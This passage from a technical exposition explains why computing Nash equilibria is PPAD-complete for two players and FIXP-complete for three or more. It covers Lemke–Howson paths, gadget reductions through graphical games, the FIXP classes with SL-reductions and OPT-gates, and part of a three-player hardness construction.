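Daskalakis and colleagues carry out the same construction for Nash's map on the profiles of a game, using a path-following rule that van der Laan and Talman published in 1982. They first show that in a game with r players, n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, changing every probability by at most δ changes the map's output by at most (1 + 2rn(n + 1))δ, which is 661δ for three players with ten actions each. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 in such a three-player game, their formulas give a grid that divides the unit interval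 into about 2.6 trillion steps. A profile on this grid has 30 probabilities of 42 bits each, so writing it down takes fewer than 1,300 bits. In general, the length grows polynomially with the size of the game and the number of binary digits in ε. Finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore in PPAD for any fixed number of players, even when ε is given in binary as part of the input.

### The Lemke–Howson path

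Lemke and Howson published an algorithm in 1964 that follows a path to an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, explain it with labels. Each action of either player has a label, and a pair of strategies carries that label if the action is unused or is a best response. The pair is an equilibrium exactly when it carries all the labels, since every action in use is then a best response.

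The algorithm works with two vectors of non-negative numbers, one for each player, that need not sum to 1. Their size is limited by a different rule: no action may earn more than 1 against the opponent's vector, and an action counts as a best response when it earns exactly 1. The starting point has both vectors equal to zero. It carries every label, because no action is in use, but it is not a pair of strategies. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

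1. Choose any label and drop it, by raising the corresponding action from zero until the pair gains a new label.
2. If the new label is the one dropped at the start, stop. Otherwise the pair now carries the new label twice, once through each player's vector. Drop the older copy by changing the vector that holds it, until another label appears, and repeat this step.
3. At the end, divide each vector by its sum to obtain probabilities.

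In the penalty kick, suppose we first drop the label "dive left". Against the goalkeeper's vector, shooting left earns the entry for diving right, and shooting right earns the entry for diving left. Against the kicker's vector, diving left earns the entry for shooting left, and diving right earns two-thirds of the entry for shooting right.

| Step | Goalkeeper (left, right) | Kicker (left, right) | Label gained |
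|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | shoot right |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 3/2 | dive right |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 3/2 | shoot left |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 3/2 | dive left |

Dividing by the sums gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 for the goalkeeper and 2/5 and 3/5 for the kicker, which is the equilibrium we found from the indifference conditions.

The path never returns to a point it has visited, provided that no strategy has more best responses than it has actions in use. If a game violates this condition, a tiny perturbation of the payoffs restores it. Each point on the path then has one way forward and one way back, except at the ends, which can only be the zero vectors or equilibria. A game that meets the condition therefore has an odd number of equilibria, as in the example of the two friends choosing a restaurant, which had three.

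PPAD also requires the lines to have a direction that we can work out locally. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) shows how to get this direction from the signs of determinants. This is the "directed parity argument" that places the two-player problem in PPAD (Savani and von Stengel, 2004, *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game*).

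The path can be exponentially long whichever label the algorithm drops first, and that label is its only free choice. Savani and von Stengel showed this in 2006 by constructing a family of games with d actions per player, for even d. In these games, the longest path grows in proportion to φ<sup>3d/2</sup> and the shortest to φ<sup>3d/4</sup>, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. Even the shortest path roughly doubles with every two actions added per player. At d = 100, φ<sup>3d/4</sup> is about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

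Each of these games has a single equilibrium, which uses all the actions, so guessing the full supports and solving linear equations finds it quickly. Savani and von Stengel therefore extend the construction to games in which the players have different numbers of actions, where Lemke–Howson still takes exponentially many steps and trying supports takes exponential time on average. These results rule out both algorithms as fast general methods but leave open whether another algorithm could be fast. Lemke–Howson may also be solving a harder problem than necessary. According to Goldberg, finding the specific equilibria that path-following methods reach is PSPACE-complete, whereas the original problem accepts any equilibrium.

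### From lines to a coloured cube

Evidence that no efficient algorithm exists requires a reduction in the other direction, which turns any End-of-Line instance into a game whose equilibria reveal an end of a line. Papadimitriou proved in the 1990s that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete and conjectured the same for equilibria. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium*, proved the conjecture for games with four or more players. Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, soon extended the result to three players. Within months, Chen and Deng proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete too, although many researchers had expected it to be easier because it has rational solutions and resembles linear programming.

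The reduction of Daskalakis and colleagues begins with a discrete version of Brouwer's problem. Cut the unit cube into tiny cubelets, with 2<sup>n</sup> along each edge. A circuit takes the position of a cubelet and returns one of four colours, which stands for the direction in which a function moves the cubelet's centre:

- Colours 1, 2 and 3 stand for a step of length α in the positive x, y or z direction.
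- Colour 0 stands for a step of −α in all three directions at once.

Here α is 2<sup>−2n</sup>, much smaller than a cubelet. Fixed colours on the faces of the cube make the function point inwards there. A fixed point can occur only where the steps cancel, which takes all four colours. The task is to find a point where cubelets of all four colours meet.

To encode an End-of-Line graph, we draw its lines inside the cube. Each vertex gets two short segments, close to two edges of the cube. Straight pieces parallel to the axes join these segments to each other and to those of the next vertex. In three dimensions, the lines can pass around each other without touching. Lines in a plane cannot do this, but Chen and Deng later proved the two-dimensional version PPAD-complete as well. Nearly all of the interior has colour 0, but the cubelets around each line have other colours. Of the four cubelets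 around any straight stretch, two have colour 3, one has colour 1 and one has colour 2.

Colour 0 touches the outside of the sheath everywhere, but it can meet all three other colours only where a sheath stops, at the end of a line. The line from 0<sup>n</sup> starts in a corner of the cube, where its sheath merges with the colours on the faces, so the known end does not create a solution. A small circuit can compute the colour of any cubelet, because the cubelet's position determines which line could pass through it, and evaluating S and P shows whether that line exists.

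### Players who add

We next replace the colouring circuit with arithmetic on real numbers. We extract the leading binary digits of a point's coordinates to find its cubelet, compute the cubelet's colour, add the corresponding step to the point and require the result to equal the original point. Chen and colleagues call such a system a generalized circuit. Unlike an ordinary circuit, it may contain loops, and a solution is a set of values that satisfies every gate at once. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) gives a related construction, in which a polynomial number of linear gates computes a continuous function with the required steps.

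We then build a game with one player for each value in the circuit, plus some helper players. Most players have two actions, 0 and 1, and a player's probability of choosing 1 represents its value. There are many players, but each one's payoff depends on at most three others, so the game has a short description. This is called a graphical game.

Suppose players a and b each hold a value, and we want player c to hold the sum. We add a helper player, w, and choose the payoffs as follows.

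| Player | Payoff from action 0 | Payoff from action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 for each of a and b who plays 1 | 1 if c plays 1 |
| c | 1 if w plays 1 | 1 if w plays 0 |

Let p<sub>a</sub>, p<sub>b</sub> and p<sub>c</sub> be the probabilities with which a, b and c play 1. The helper expects p<sub>a</sub> + p<sub>b</sub> from action 0 and p<sub>c</sub> from action 1, while c wants to choose differently from the helper. If p<sub>c</sub> were greater than p<sub>a</sub> + p<sub>b</sub>, the helper would always play 1. Then c would always play 0, so p<sub>c</sub> would be zero, which is a contradiction. If p<sub>c</sub> were less than both p<sub>a</sub> + p<sub>b</sub> and 1, the helper would always play 0 and c would always play 1, another contradiction. In every equilibrium, therefore,

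p<sub>c</sub> = min(p<sub>a</sub> + p<sub>b</sub>, 1).

For example, if p<sub>a</sub> = 0.2 and p<sub>b</sub> = 0.5, then c plays 1 with probability 0.7 and the helper tosses a fair coin. The helper and c have the same roles as the bettor and the follower in the game that squared probabilities.

The gate also works approximately in a well-supported ε-equilibrium. The helper still avoids any action whose payoff is more than ε below the other's, so the same argument gives the sum to within ε. Other payoffs for the helper produce gates that copy a value, subtract one value from another or multiply a value by a constant. The construction does not need to multiply two players' probabilities together.

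Logic gates are simpler because their inputs should be exactly 0 or 1. In an "or" gate, the output player earns 1/4 for playing 0. If it plays 1, it earns 1/2 for each input player who also plays 1, so playing 1 is better exactly when at least one input is 1. Raising the payoff for playing 0 to 3/4 gives an "and" gate.

### Comparisons near a tie

Extracting binary digits requires comparisons. To read the first three digits of 0.7, we compare it with 1/2 and write 1, which leaves 0.2. We compare 0.2 with 1/4 and write 0, then compare it with 1/8 and write 1. A comparison gate needs only one new player, d, who earns 1 from action 0 if a plays 1, and earns 1 from action 1 if b plays 1. Action 0 has expected payoff p<sub>a</sub> and action 1 has expected payoff p<sub>b</sub>, so d plays 1 if p<sub>b</sub> is greater and 0 if p<sub>a</sub> is greater.

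If the two are equal, d is indifferent and may play 1 with any probability. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, d may also do this whenever they differ by at most ε. A "digit" could then be 0.3, and the logic gates that receive it could output anything. At the boundary between two cubelets, this could create a false equilibrium at a point where the four colours do not meet.

No other gate design can avoid the problem. Suppose a comparison gate always returned 0 on a tie, p<sub>b</sub> were fixed at 1, and a copying gate made p<sub>a</sub> equal to d's probability of playing 1. If p<sub>a</sub> = 1, there is a tie, so the comparison gate returns 0 and p<sub>a</sub> must be 0. If p<sub>a</sub> < 1, the comparison gate returns 1 and p<sub>a</sub> must be 1. The game would therefore have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem.

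Daskalakis and colleagues get around this by evaluating the colour at many nearby points and averaging the resulting steps. The points form a lattice of 41 × 41 × 41 = 68,921 points with spacing α. The lattice is much smaller than a cubelet, so in each direction at most one of its 41 layers can lie too close to a boundary. At most 3 × 41² = 5,043 points, or about 7% of the total, are therefore unreliable.

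The loop in the circuit forces the average step to be almost zero in equilibrium. The unreliable points can shift this average only a little, so the steps from the reliable points must nearly cancel. Suppose colour 1 were missing from the reliable points. Then only colour 0 would affect the x coordinate, always pushing it down, so colour 0 would have to be rare. Colour 2 or colour 3 would then be common, pushing y or z up with little to balance it. Similar arguments show that none of the other colours can be missing. All four colours therefore occur close to the equilibrium point, and reading off its leading digits solves the Brouwer problem.

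The averaging works only if the gate errors are much smaller than α, so Daskalakis and colleagues set ε = α² = 2<sup>−4n</sup>. This is extremely small, but it can be written in only about 4n binary digits.

### From many players to two

A payoff table for all these players would be exponentially large, so the last step gives their decisions to a few representatives, each acting for a group of the old players. A representative's actions are pairs such as "player c, action 1", and its payoff is roughly what c would have received. To recover c's value, we divide the representative's probability of choosing "c, action 1" by the total probability of both of c's actions.

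A representative might prefer to act only for the old players with the highest payoffs. To prevent this, the reduction makes pairs of representatives play a second, high-stakes game at the same time. Each representative numbers its old players, and one wins a large amount M from the other whenever both choose the same number. To avoid being exploited, each must spread its probability almost evenly over the numbers. The second game's payoffs do not depend on whether an old player's action is 0 or 1, so the original payoffs still determine that choice.

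The number of representatives needed depends on which players affect each other's payoffs. In the addition gate, the helper's payoff depends on a, b and c. If these four players all have different representatives, the payoff table can show the helper's payoff for every combination of their actions. Extra copying gates make such an assignment possible throughout the game, so four representatives are enough. To reduce the number to three, Daskalakis and colleagues redesign the addition gate so that each player's payoff depends on at most two others, which raises the gate's maximum error from ε to 81ε.

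Two representatives are enough because the gates used here have additive payoffs. The helper's expected payoff from action 0 is p<sub>a</sub> + p<sub>b</sub>, and each term involves only one other player. One representative can act for the helpers and another for a, b and c. The second representative never acts for a and b at the same time, but the expected payoff depends only on their separate probabilities. A gate that multiplied p<sub>a</sub> by p<sub>b</sub> would need both actions at once. Daskalakis and colleagues use this observation to give a short proof of Chen and Deng's theorem. Chen and Deng did not use graphical games and built the two-player game directly from a generalized circuit, with two actions per player for each value in the circuit.

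### What is PPAD-complete

Combining membership with hardness, the following two problems are PPAD-complete:

- finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game;
- finding an ε-equilibrium of a game with any fixed number of players, two or more, when ε is part of the input in binary.

The ε-equilibrium result also holds for the well-supported version, because there are polynomial-time conversions between the two notions. Chen and colleagues note that finding an exact two-player equilibrium remains PPAD-complete even when every payoff is 0 or 1, so the difficulty does not come from large or complicated payoffs.

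The hardness proof reduces Brouwer's fixed-point problem to finding equilibria in games, the reverse of Nash's existence proof. A fast algorithm for either of the problems above would therefore find approximate fixed points quickly. Daskalakis and colleagues take this as evidence that Nash's reliance on Brouwer's theorem was unavoidable.

With three or more players, PPAD-completeness covers finding profiles with small regret, but not finding profiles close to an exact equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues caution that their approximate equilibria may not be close to exact ones. Choosing a smaller ε does not extend the membership proof to profiles close to exact equilibria, because for the three-player games built from repeated squaring, ε would have to be so small that the circuits S and P would be too large to construct in polynomial time.

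## FIXP, the class of algebraic fixed points

Etessami and Yannakakis defined FIXP for search problems whose solutions may all be irrational. The input includes a continuous function, and only its exact fixed points count as solutions. To place a problem in PPAD, by contrast, we cut the function's domain into tiny cells and look for a cell whose points the function barely moves.

### The definition

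An instance of the basic problem has two parts:

- a domain D, which is a nonempty, bounded region of n-dimensional space given by a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients;
- an algebraic circuit that computes a function F from D to itself. The circuit starts from the n coordinates of a point x and some rational constants. Each gate applies +, −, ×, /, max or min to two earlier values, and the last n gates give the coordinates of F(x).

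The solutions are the points x in D with F(x) = x. The circuit must never divide by zero on D, and its output must always lie in D. All six operations are continuous when nothing is divided by zero, so F is continuous and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) notes that there is no obvious way to check these conditions for a given circuit, so the definition admits only circuits that satisfy them. FIXP consists of all search problems that reduce to this basic problem under a restricted kind of reduction.

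A very small example has the interval from 1 to 2 as its domain and

F(x) = x/2 + 1/x.

Three gates compute F, and F's values on the interval lie between √2 and 3/2. A fixed point satisfies x/2 = 1/x, so the only one in the interval is √2, which is irrational even though the circuit's only constants are 1 and 2. Circuits can be far shorter than the polynomials they compute, because repeated squaring doubles the exponent at every gate.

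The circuit is a finite description of F, so an ordinary computer can write it down without carrying out the operations on real numbers that it describes.

### Why the reductions are restricted

In an ordinary reduction between search problems, the procedure g that converts solutions back to the original problem works on strings of bits. If the solution of the new problem is an irrational vector y, it has no finite binary expansion, so we cannot give it to g. We could give g an approximation of y, but an arbitrary g might return something far from any solution of the original problem. For example, g might test whether a coordinate is exactly zero, and even a very small error can change the result.

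Etessami and Yannakakis therefore allow g to do only one thing. Each coordinate of the original solution must come from a single coordinate of the new one by

x<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>y<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>,

where a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are rational numbers that a polynomial-time algorithm computes from the instance. They call this a separable linear reduction, or SL-reduction. Suppose that x<sub>1</sub> = 4y<sub>3</sub> − 1. To know x<sub>1</sub> to within 0.01, we need y<sub>3</sub> to within 0.0025. To decide whether x<sub>1</sub> is at least 1/2, we ask whether y<sub>3</sub> is at least 3/8. The same reduction thus works for exact solutions, for approximations and for yes-or-no questions.

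*On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) uses SL-reductions to classify exact equilibria among automated bidders in advertising auctions. The corresponding result for near-exact equilibria follows as a corollary, with the error bound rescaled, which saves a separate proof.

### Nash's function

To show that the equilibrium problem is in FIXP, we need a circuit whose fixed points are the equilibria, and the function from Nash's 1951 proof provides one. Let x<sub>ij</sub> be the probability with which player i plays action j. The gain g<sub>ij</sub>(x) is the expected payoff of action j minus the player's current expected payoff, with the other players' strategies held fixed. Nash's function replaces x<sub>ij</sub> by

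F(x)<sub>ij</sub> = (x<sub>ij</sub> + max(0, g<sub>ij</sub>(x))) / (1 + Σ<sub>l</sub> max(0, g<sub>il</sub>(x))),

where l runs over all of player i's actions. The numerator raises the probability of each action that would do better than the current strategy, and the denominator makes the player's probabilities sum to 1 again.

If x is an equilibrium, no action has a positive gain, so the function leaves x unchanged. For the converse, suppose that x is a fixed point and let S be the sum of player i's positive gains. Multiplying out the denominator gives

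x<sub>ij</sub>S = max(0, g<sub>ij</sub>(x)) for every action j.

If S were positive, every action that player i uses would have a positive gain, so it would earn more than the player's current expected payoff. But that payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions in use, so they cannot all exceed it. S is therefore zero for every player, no one can gain by deviating, and x is an equilibrium.

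The rest of the membership proof is checking the definition. The domain is the set of profiles, defined by the conditions x<sub>ij</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>ij</sub> = 1. Expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and table entries, with at most one term per cell of the payoff table, so the circuit has polynomial size. The denominator is at least 1, so the circuit never divides by zero. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore in FIXP for any number of players.

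In the game of A and B, suppose again that all three players pick A with probability 0.7. On the payoff scale from −1 to 1, A earns 0.02 and B earns 0. A's gain is the regret of 0.006 found earlier and B's gain is negative, so the new probability of A is

(0.7 + 0.006) / (1 + 0.006) ≈ 0.7018.

This step covers about a quarter of the distance to 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071. Repeating it is not a general method for finding equilibria, because Nash's function need not bring points closer together, so the sequence is not guaranteed to converge.

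The distance Nash's function moves a profile is closely related to regret. Let n be the largest number of actions any player has. Etessami and Yannakakis show that if every regret is at most ε, no probability moves by more than (n + 1)ε. Conversely, with payoffs between 0 and 1, a profile whose probabilities all move by less than ε²/(16n³) is an ε-equilibrium. Points that Nash's function almost fixes therefore correspond to ε-equilibria, while points near its fixed points are close to exact equilibria.

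### Exact solutions, decisions and approximations

No ordinary computer can print all the digits of an irrational solution, so FIXP has companion classes for the finite information we might want instead. Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, whose only equilibrium has probabilities of about 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303, illustrates the differences:

- FIXP itself concerns the exact solution, in which the third probability is (√13 − 3)/2.
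- FIXP<sub>d</sub> contains decision problems, such as whether the third probability is at least 0.3. Here the answer is yes.
- FIXP<sub>a</sub> contains approximation problems. The input includes a rational ε > 0, and the task is to find a rational point within ε of an exact solution in every coordinate. For ε = 0.01, the profile (0.57, 0.59, 0.30) is acceptable.
- FIXP<sub>pc</sub> contains partial computation problems, where the task is to find the first k binary digits of a solution. The third probability begins 0.010.

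In FIXP<sub>a</sub>, ε is given in binary, so a polynomial-time algorithm's running time would grow only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. Some definitions measure the error differently. For example, *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) uses Euclidean distance. This doesn't change the class, because with n coordinates the two measures differ by a factor of at most √n.

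When a problem has several solutions, a yes-or-no question about them can have different answers for different solutions. In the game of A and B, for example, the first player picks A with probability at least 0.7 in the symmetric equilibrium, but always picks B in another equilibrium. Under the definition of FIXP<sub>d</sub>, either answer is correct in such cases, so knowing one solution is enough to answer correctly. Deciding whether some solution has a given property is a different and often harder problem. Etessami and Yannakakis give the example of colouring a graph so that neighbours have different colours. Finding a legal colouring is trivial, since every vertex can have its own colour, but deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-hard.

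The exact, decision and approximation versions of one problem can differ in difficulty. In the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, two players with opposed interests play a series of small games, and the series ends after each game with a probability of at least q. The values of such a game may be irrational. They are the only fixed point of a function that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most 1 − q. An almost fixed point, which the function moves by only a small distance δ, is therefore within δ/q of the true values. With q = 0.1, for example, a point that moves by 0.001 is within 0.01 of them. Etessami and Yannakakis use this bound to place the approximation problem in PPAD. Deciding whether a value is at least a given rational number seems harder, because it is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with an integer, which nobody has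 shown to be even in NP.

### Other gates and other domains

Many other lists of gates give the same class as the list in the definition. Etessami and Yannakakis originally included gates for square roots, cube roots and so on. Their hardness proof, the subject of the next section, turns any circuit with such gates into a three-player game. Nash's function then turns the game back into a circuit without root gates, so the root gates were unnecessary.

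Division is also unnecessary, but showing this requires replacing Nash's function, which contains a division, with another that has the same fixed points. For each player, the new function adds each action's expected payoff to its probability, subtracts the same number t from every sum, and replaces any negative results with zero, where t is chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1. In the game of A and B at probability 0.7, the sums are 0.72 for A and 0.30 for B. Their total exceeds 1 by 0.02, so t = 0.01 and the new probabilities are 0.71 and 0.29.

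At a fixed point of this function, every action in use must earn exactly t, and every unused action must earn at most t, which makes the profile an equilibrium. Conversely, in an equilibrium the right t is the player's expected payoff, and subtracting it restores the original probabilities. To find t without division, the circuit sorts a player's sums into decreasing order z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>, …, using pairs of max and min gates, and takes the largest of

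z<sub>1</sub> − 1, (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> − 1)/2, (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> + z<sub>3</sub> − 1)/3, …

The divisors are constants, so each division is just multiplication by 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The constant −1 also lets us replace subtraction and min, leaving only +, × and max. Etessami and Yannakakis left open whether + and × alone are enough.

Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, found an even more economical set. It uses the generalized circuits from the PPAD proof, with values between 0 and 1, but now every gate must hold exactly. One type of gate computes ax + by + c for rational constants a, b and c and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The other computes 1/(1 + τx), where τ can be any fixed positive rational number. Finding an exact solution of such a circuit is FIXP-complete, even though no gate multiplies two values. Reciprocals can do the work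 of multiplication because

1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x).

The reciprocal of this difference, minus x, is x². Squares then give products, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Shimizu wanted a set without multiplication because it is hard to make equilibrium conditions in auction models enforce an exact product.

The domain is equally flexible. Suppose that D is a ball with centre c and radius r. Enclose it in a box, and pull every point x of the box that lies outside the ball straight towards c until it reaches the surface:

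π(x) = c + (x − c)/max(1, |x − c|/r).

The map π does not move points already in the ball. Applying π and then F always gives a point in the ball, so the new function on the box has the same fixed points as F. Rescaling the box to a unit cube changes each coordinate separately and linearly, as an SL-reduction allows. Similar constructions work for ellipsoids, simplexes and all the polytopes in the definition.

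### Piecewise-linear circuits and PPAD

Suppose we keep +, −, max and min but allow multiplication only by rational constants. Etessami and Yannakakis call the resulting class Linear-FIXP and prove that it equals PPAD. The functions in Linear-FIXP are piecewise linear, meaning that each function's domain divides into cells, perhaps exponentially many, and the function is linear on each one.

To find an exact fixed point of such a function in PPAD, we start from an almost fixed point and correct it. Take the function

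F(x) = max(1 − 2x, x/2)

on the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose that a Sperner walk has led us to 0.3334, which F moves to 0.3332. At this point, 1 − 2x is the larger of the two inputs to the max gate. We therefore assume that it is also larger at the fixed point and solve 1 − 2x = x, which gives exactly 1/3.

In general, we run the circuit on the almost fixed point and record which input each max and min gate selects. This record gives linear inequalities that describe the cell and a linear formula for F on it. A linear program then finds the point of the cell, including its boundary, that F moves least. As when we correct ε-equilibria of two-player games, this smallest movement cannot be positive but extremely small. So if F moved our starting point little enough, the minimum is zero and the program has found an exact fixed point.

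The proof of the other inclusion uses the function that avoids division. In a two-player game, the expected payoff of an action is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the function is piecewise linear. Since finding a two-player equilibrium is PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD reduces to a problem in Linear-FIXP. Nash's original function would not work here because it is not piecewise linear even for two players.

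The theorem makes it possible to define both classes in terms of circuits, as *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* does for PPAD and FIXP<sub>a</sub>.

| | PPAD | FIXP |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | +, −, max, min, multiplication by constants | the same, plus multiplication of two variables |
| Equilibrium problem | exact, two players | exact, three or more players |
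| Solutions that always exist | rational, of polynomial length | algebraic, possibly all irrational |

An algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. FIXP differs from PPAD in allowing two variables to be multiplied, an operation that appears in games with three or more players. Exactness does not separate the classes, since PPAD also contains exact problems. FIXP contains PPAD because piecewise-linear circuits are a special case of the circuits that define FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis conjecture that FIXP is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

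### Optimisation as a gate

Nash's function is ingenious, and proving that some other equilibrium problem is in FIXP used to require a similar invention. The simplest proof that equilibria exist is more direct: send each profile to the players' best responses and apply Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions with several possible values. Player i's best responses are the solutions of a linear program, namely to

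maximise Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>j</sub> y<sub>j</sub> = 1 and all y<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0,

where v<sub>j</sub> is the expected payoff of action j against the other players' current strategies. We would like a gate that solves this program, but no combination of the standard gates can do so for every input. With two actions, the solution jumps from (0, 1) to (1, 0) as v<sub>1</sub> rises past v<sub>2</sub>, whereas every circuit computes a continuous function.

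Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues get around this by observing that a gate inside a FIXP circuit has to work correctly only at the fixed points of the whole circuit. They call such a gate a pseudogate. For two actions, let d = v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>2</sub> be the advantage of the first action. We add a variable y between 0 and 1 for its probability, and have the circuit replace y by

min(1, max(0, y + d)).

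The formula leaves y unchanged only at 1 if d is positive and only at 0 if d is negative. If d is zero, it leaves every y unchanged. At a fixed point, y is therefore a best response, even though the formula is continuous. In the game of A and B, when all three players use the same probability p, the formula maps p to p + 1 − 2p², cut off at 0 and 1, and its only fixed point is 1/√2.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues extend this to an "OPT-gate" for linear programs and, more generally, for minimising a convex function under convex constraints. The gate keeps a candidate solution among the circuit's variables and updates it as follows:

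1. Use the two-action construction as a switch for each constraint, which is fully on if the candidate violates the constraint and off if the candidate satisfies it with room to spare. An equality constraint has a switch that can push in either direction.
2. Give the objective a weight of 1 minus the largest switch value, so that it counts for nothing while any constraint is violated.
3. Move the candidate in the direction that improves the objective, multiplied by this weight, and away from violating the constraints whose switches are on.
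4. Cut off each coordinate at a given bound.

At a fixed point, all these pushes cancel or press against the bound. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the candidate is then an optimal solution if the constraints meet two conditions. Some point strictly inside the bounds must satisfy every equality and strictly satisfy every inequality, and no equality may be a combination of the others.

Some conditions of this kind are unavoidable. One example is maximising x<sub>2</sub> subject to x<sub>1</sub> + ax<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0 and x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, with both variables between −1 and 1. The solution is (0, 0) for every positive a, but (0, 1) for a = 0. If a pseudogate returned (0, 0) for every positive a, continuity would make (0, 0) a possible output at a = 0 too, where it is wrong. The bound is also necessary, because the largest x with ax ≤ 1 is 1/a, which grows without limit as a approaches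 zero.

With the OPT-gate, proving membership for Nash equilibria only requires writing down each player's linear program and noting that it meets the conditions. There is no longer any need to construct a continuous function or analyse its fixed points. The same proof covers games where players choose from a continuous range of strategies and each player's payoff is concave in their own choice.

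The method still requires an existence proof made up of suitable optimisation problems. The known proofs that a cake can be divided into connected pieces so that nobody envies anyone else used limits or discontinuous steps, which a circuit cannot carry out. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues could apply the gate only after finding a new proof, based on computing a maximum flow between people and the pieces they prefer.

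The OPT-gate also doesn't help prove that a problem is FIXP-hard. In the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, people use artificial money to buy probabilities of receiving items. The gate allows a short proof that finding an equilibrium of this mechanism is in FIXP, but Shimizu lists whether the problem is FIXP-hard among the questions still open in November 2026.

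## Why an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-hard

Nash's function shows that finding an exact equilibrium is no harder than finding a fixed point of an algebraic circuit. Etessami and Yannakakis prove the converse. From any such circuit, they build a three-player game in which every equilibrium contains a fixed point of the circuit, scaled down by a known constant. A small function to follow through the construction is

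F(x) = 1 − x²

on the interval from 0 to 1. Its only fixed point is (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

### Preparing the circuit

The game will represent each value as a probability, but a circuit whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1 may compute 500 or −3 along the way. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore rewrite the circuit in four steps:

1. Replace max and min with square roots. Since |a − b| = √((a − b)²), the maximum of a and b is (a + b)/2 + √((a − b)²)/2, and a minus sign before the root gives the minimum.
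2. Postpone division. The circuit stores every value as a separate numerator and denominator, so that a/b + c/d becomes the pair ad + bc and bd. Each output then needs a single division at the very end.
3. Avoid negative values. The circuit stores every number as a difference of two non-negative numbers, and multiplies by the rule (a − b)(c − d) = (ac + bd) − (ad + bc). Some subtractions remain, but only ones whose results cannot be negative.
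4. Shrink everything. For some d that is polynomial in the circuit's size, no value before the final divisions reaches 2<sup>2<sup>d</sup></sup>. The circuit computes t = 2<sup>−2<sup>d</sup></sup> by squaring 1/2 repeatedly, and multiplies all inputs and constants by t.

After the last step, the sum of two scaled values ta and tb is t(a + b), which has the right scale, but their product is t²ab, which has an extra factor of t. The circuit therefore divides each product by t to get t·ab. It multiplies before dividing because ta/t = a might exceed 1. The factor t cancels in the final divisions.

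These changes don't alter the circuit's output for any input, so its fixed points stay the same. The circuit also stays small, because d squarings produce t even though writing t out would take about 2<sup>d</sup> binary digits. It still contains divisions, so the game will need gates for division and roots as well as for addition, subtraction and multiplication. The example 1 − x² needs no preparation, since all its values already lie between 0 and 1.

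### The multiplication gate

Suppose every player answers yes or no. Two input players independently say yes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and we want an output player to say yes with probability 0.3, the product of the two. Etessami and Yannakakis adapt a design by Bubelis that adds two helper players, a mediator and a checker.

The output player earns nothing for saying yes. If it says no, it earns 1 when the mediator says yes, and loses 1 when the mediator says no and both input players say yes. The mediator earns 1 for matching the checker's answer. The checker's payoffs are as follows:

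| | Mediator says yes | Mediator says no |
|---|---|---|
| Checker says yes | −1 | 1 if the output player says yes, otherwise 0 |
| Checker says no | 1 | −1 if the output player says yes, otherwise 0 |

Let p be the output player's probability of saying yes, and m the mediator's. The checker's expected payoff is p(1 − m) − m for saying yes and the negative of this for saying no. If m were greater than p(1 − m), the checker would always say no. The mediator would then always say no too, making m zero, which contradicts the assumption. If m were less than p(1 − m), both would always say yes, making m equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So in equilibrium m = p(1 − m), which gives m = p/(1 + p).

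The mediator now lets the output player's payoffs compare p with the product of the inputs. Both input players say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the output player's expected payoff from no is

m − 0.3(1 − m) = (p − 0.3)/(1 + p).

| Output player's p | Mediator's m | Expected payoff from no | Output player's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/6 | −1/12 | always yes |
| 0.3 | 3/13 | 0 | any probability |
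| 0.4 | 2/7 | 1/14 | always no |

The output player gains by raising p to 1 when p is below 0.3 and by lowering it to 0 when p is above 0.3, so only p = 0.3 is stable. At that point, the mediator plays yes with probability 3/13 and the checker plays each of its two strategies with probability 1/2.

The bettor and follower from the repeated-squaring game can also multiply, but Bubelis's design handles every operation in the circuit. The numerator p − 0.3 is the polynomial f(x) = x − 0.3 evaluated at p, and changing the output player's payoffs gives other polynomials. To divide a by b, we use f(x) = bx − a. For a square root, the mediator and the checker get three actions each, and the mediator's equilibrium probabilities are proportional to p², p and 1. Suitable payoffs then give f(x) = x² − a. The gate works for any polynomial that has exactly one root between 0 and 1 and is at most zero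 at 0 and at least zero at 1.

### Ten players for the whole circuit

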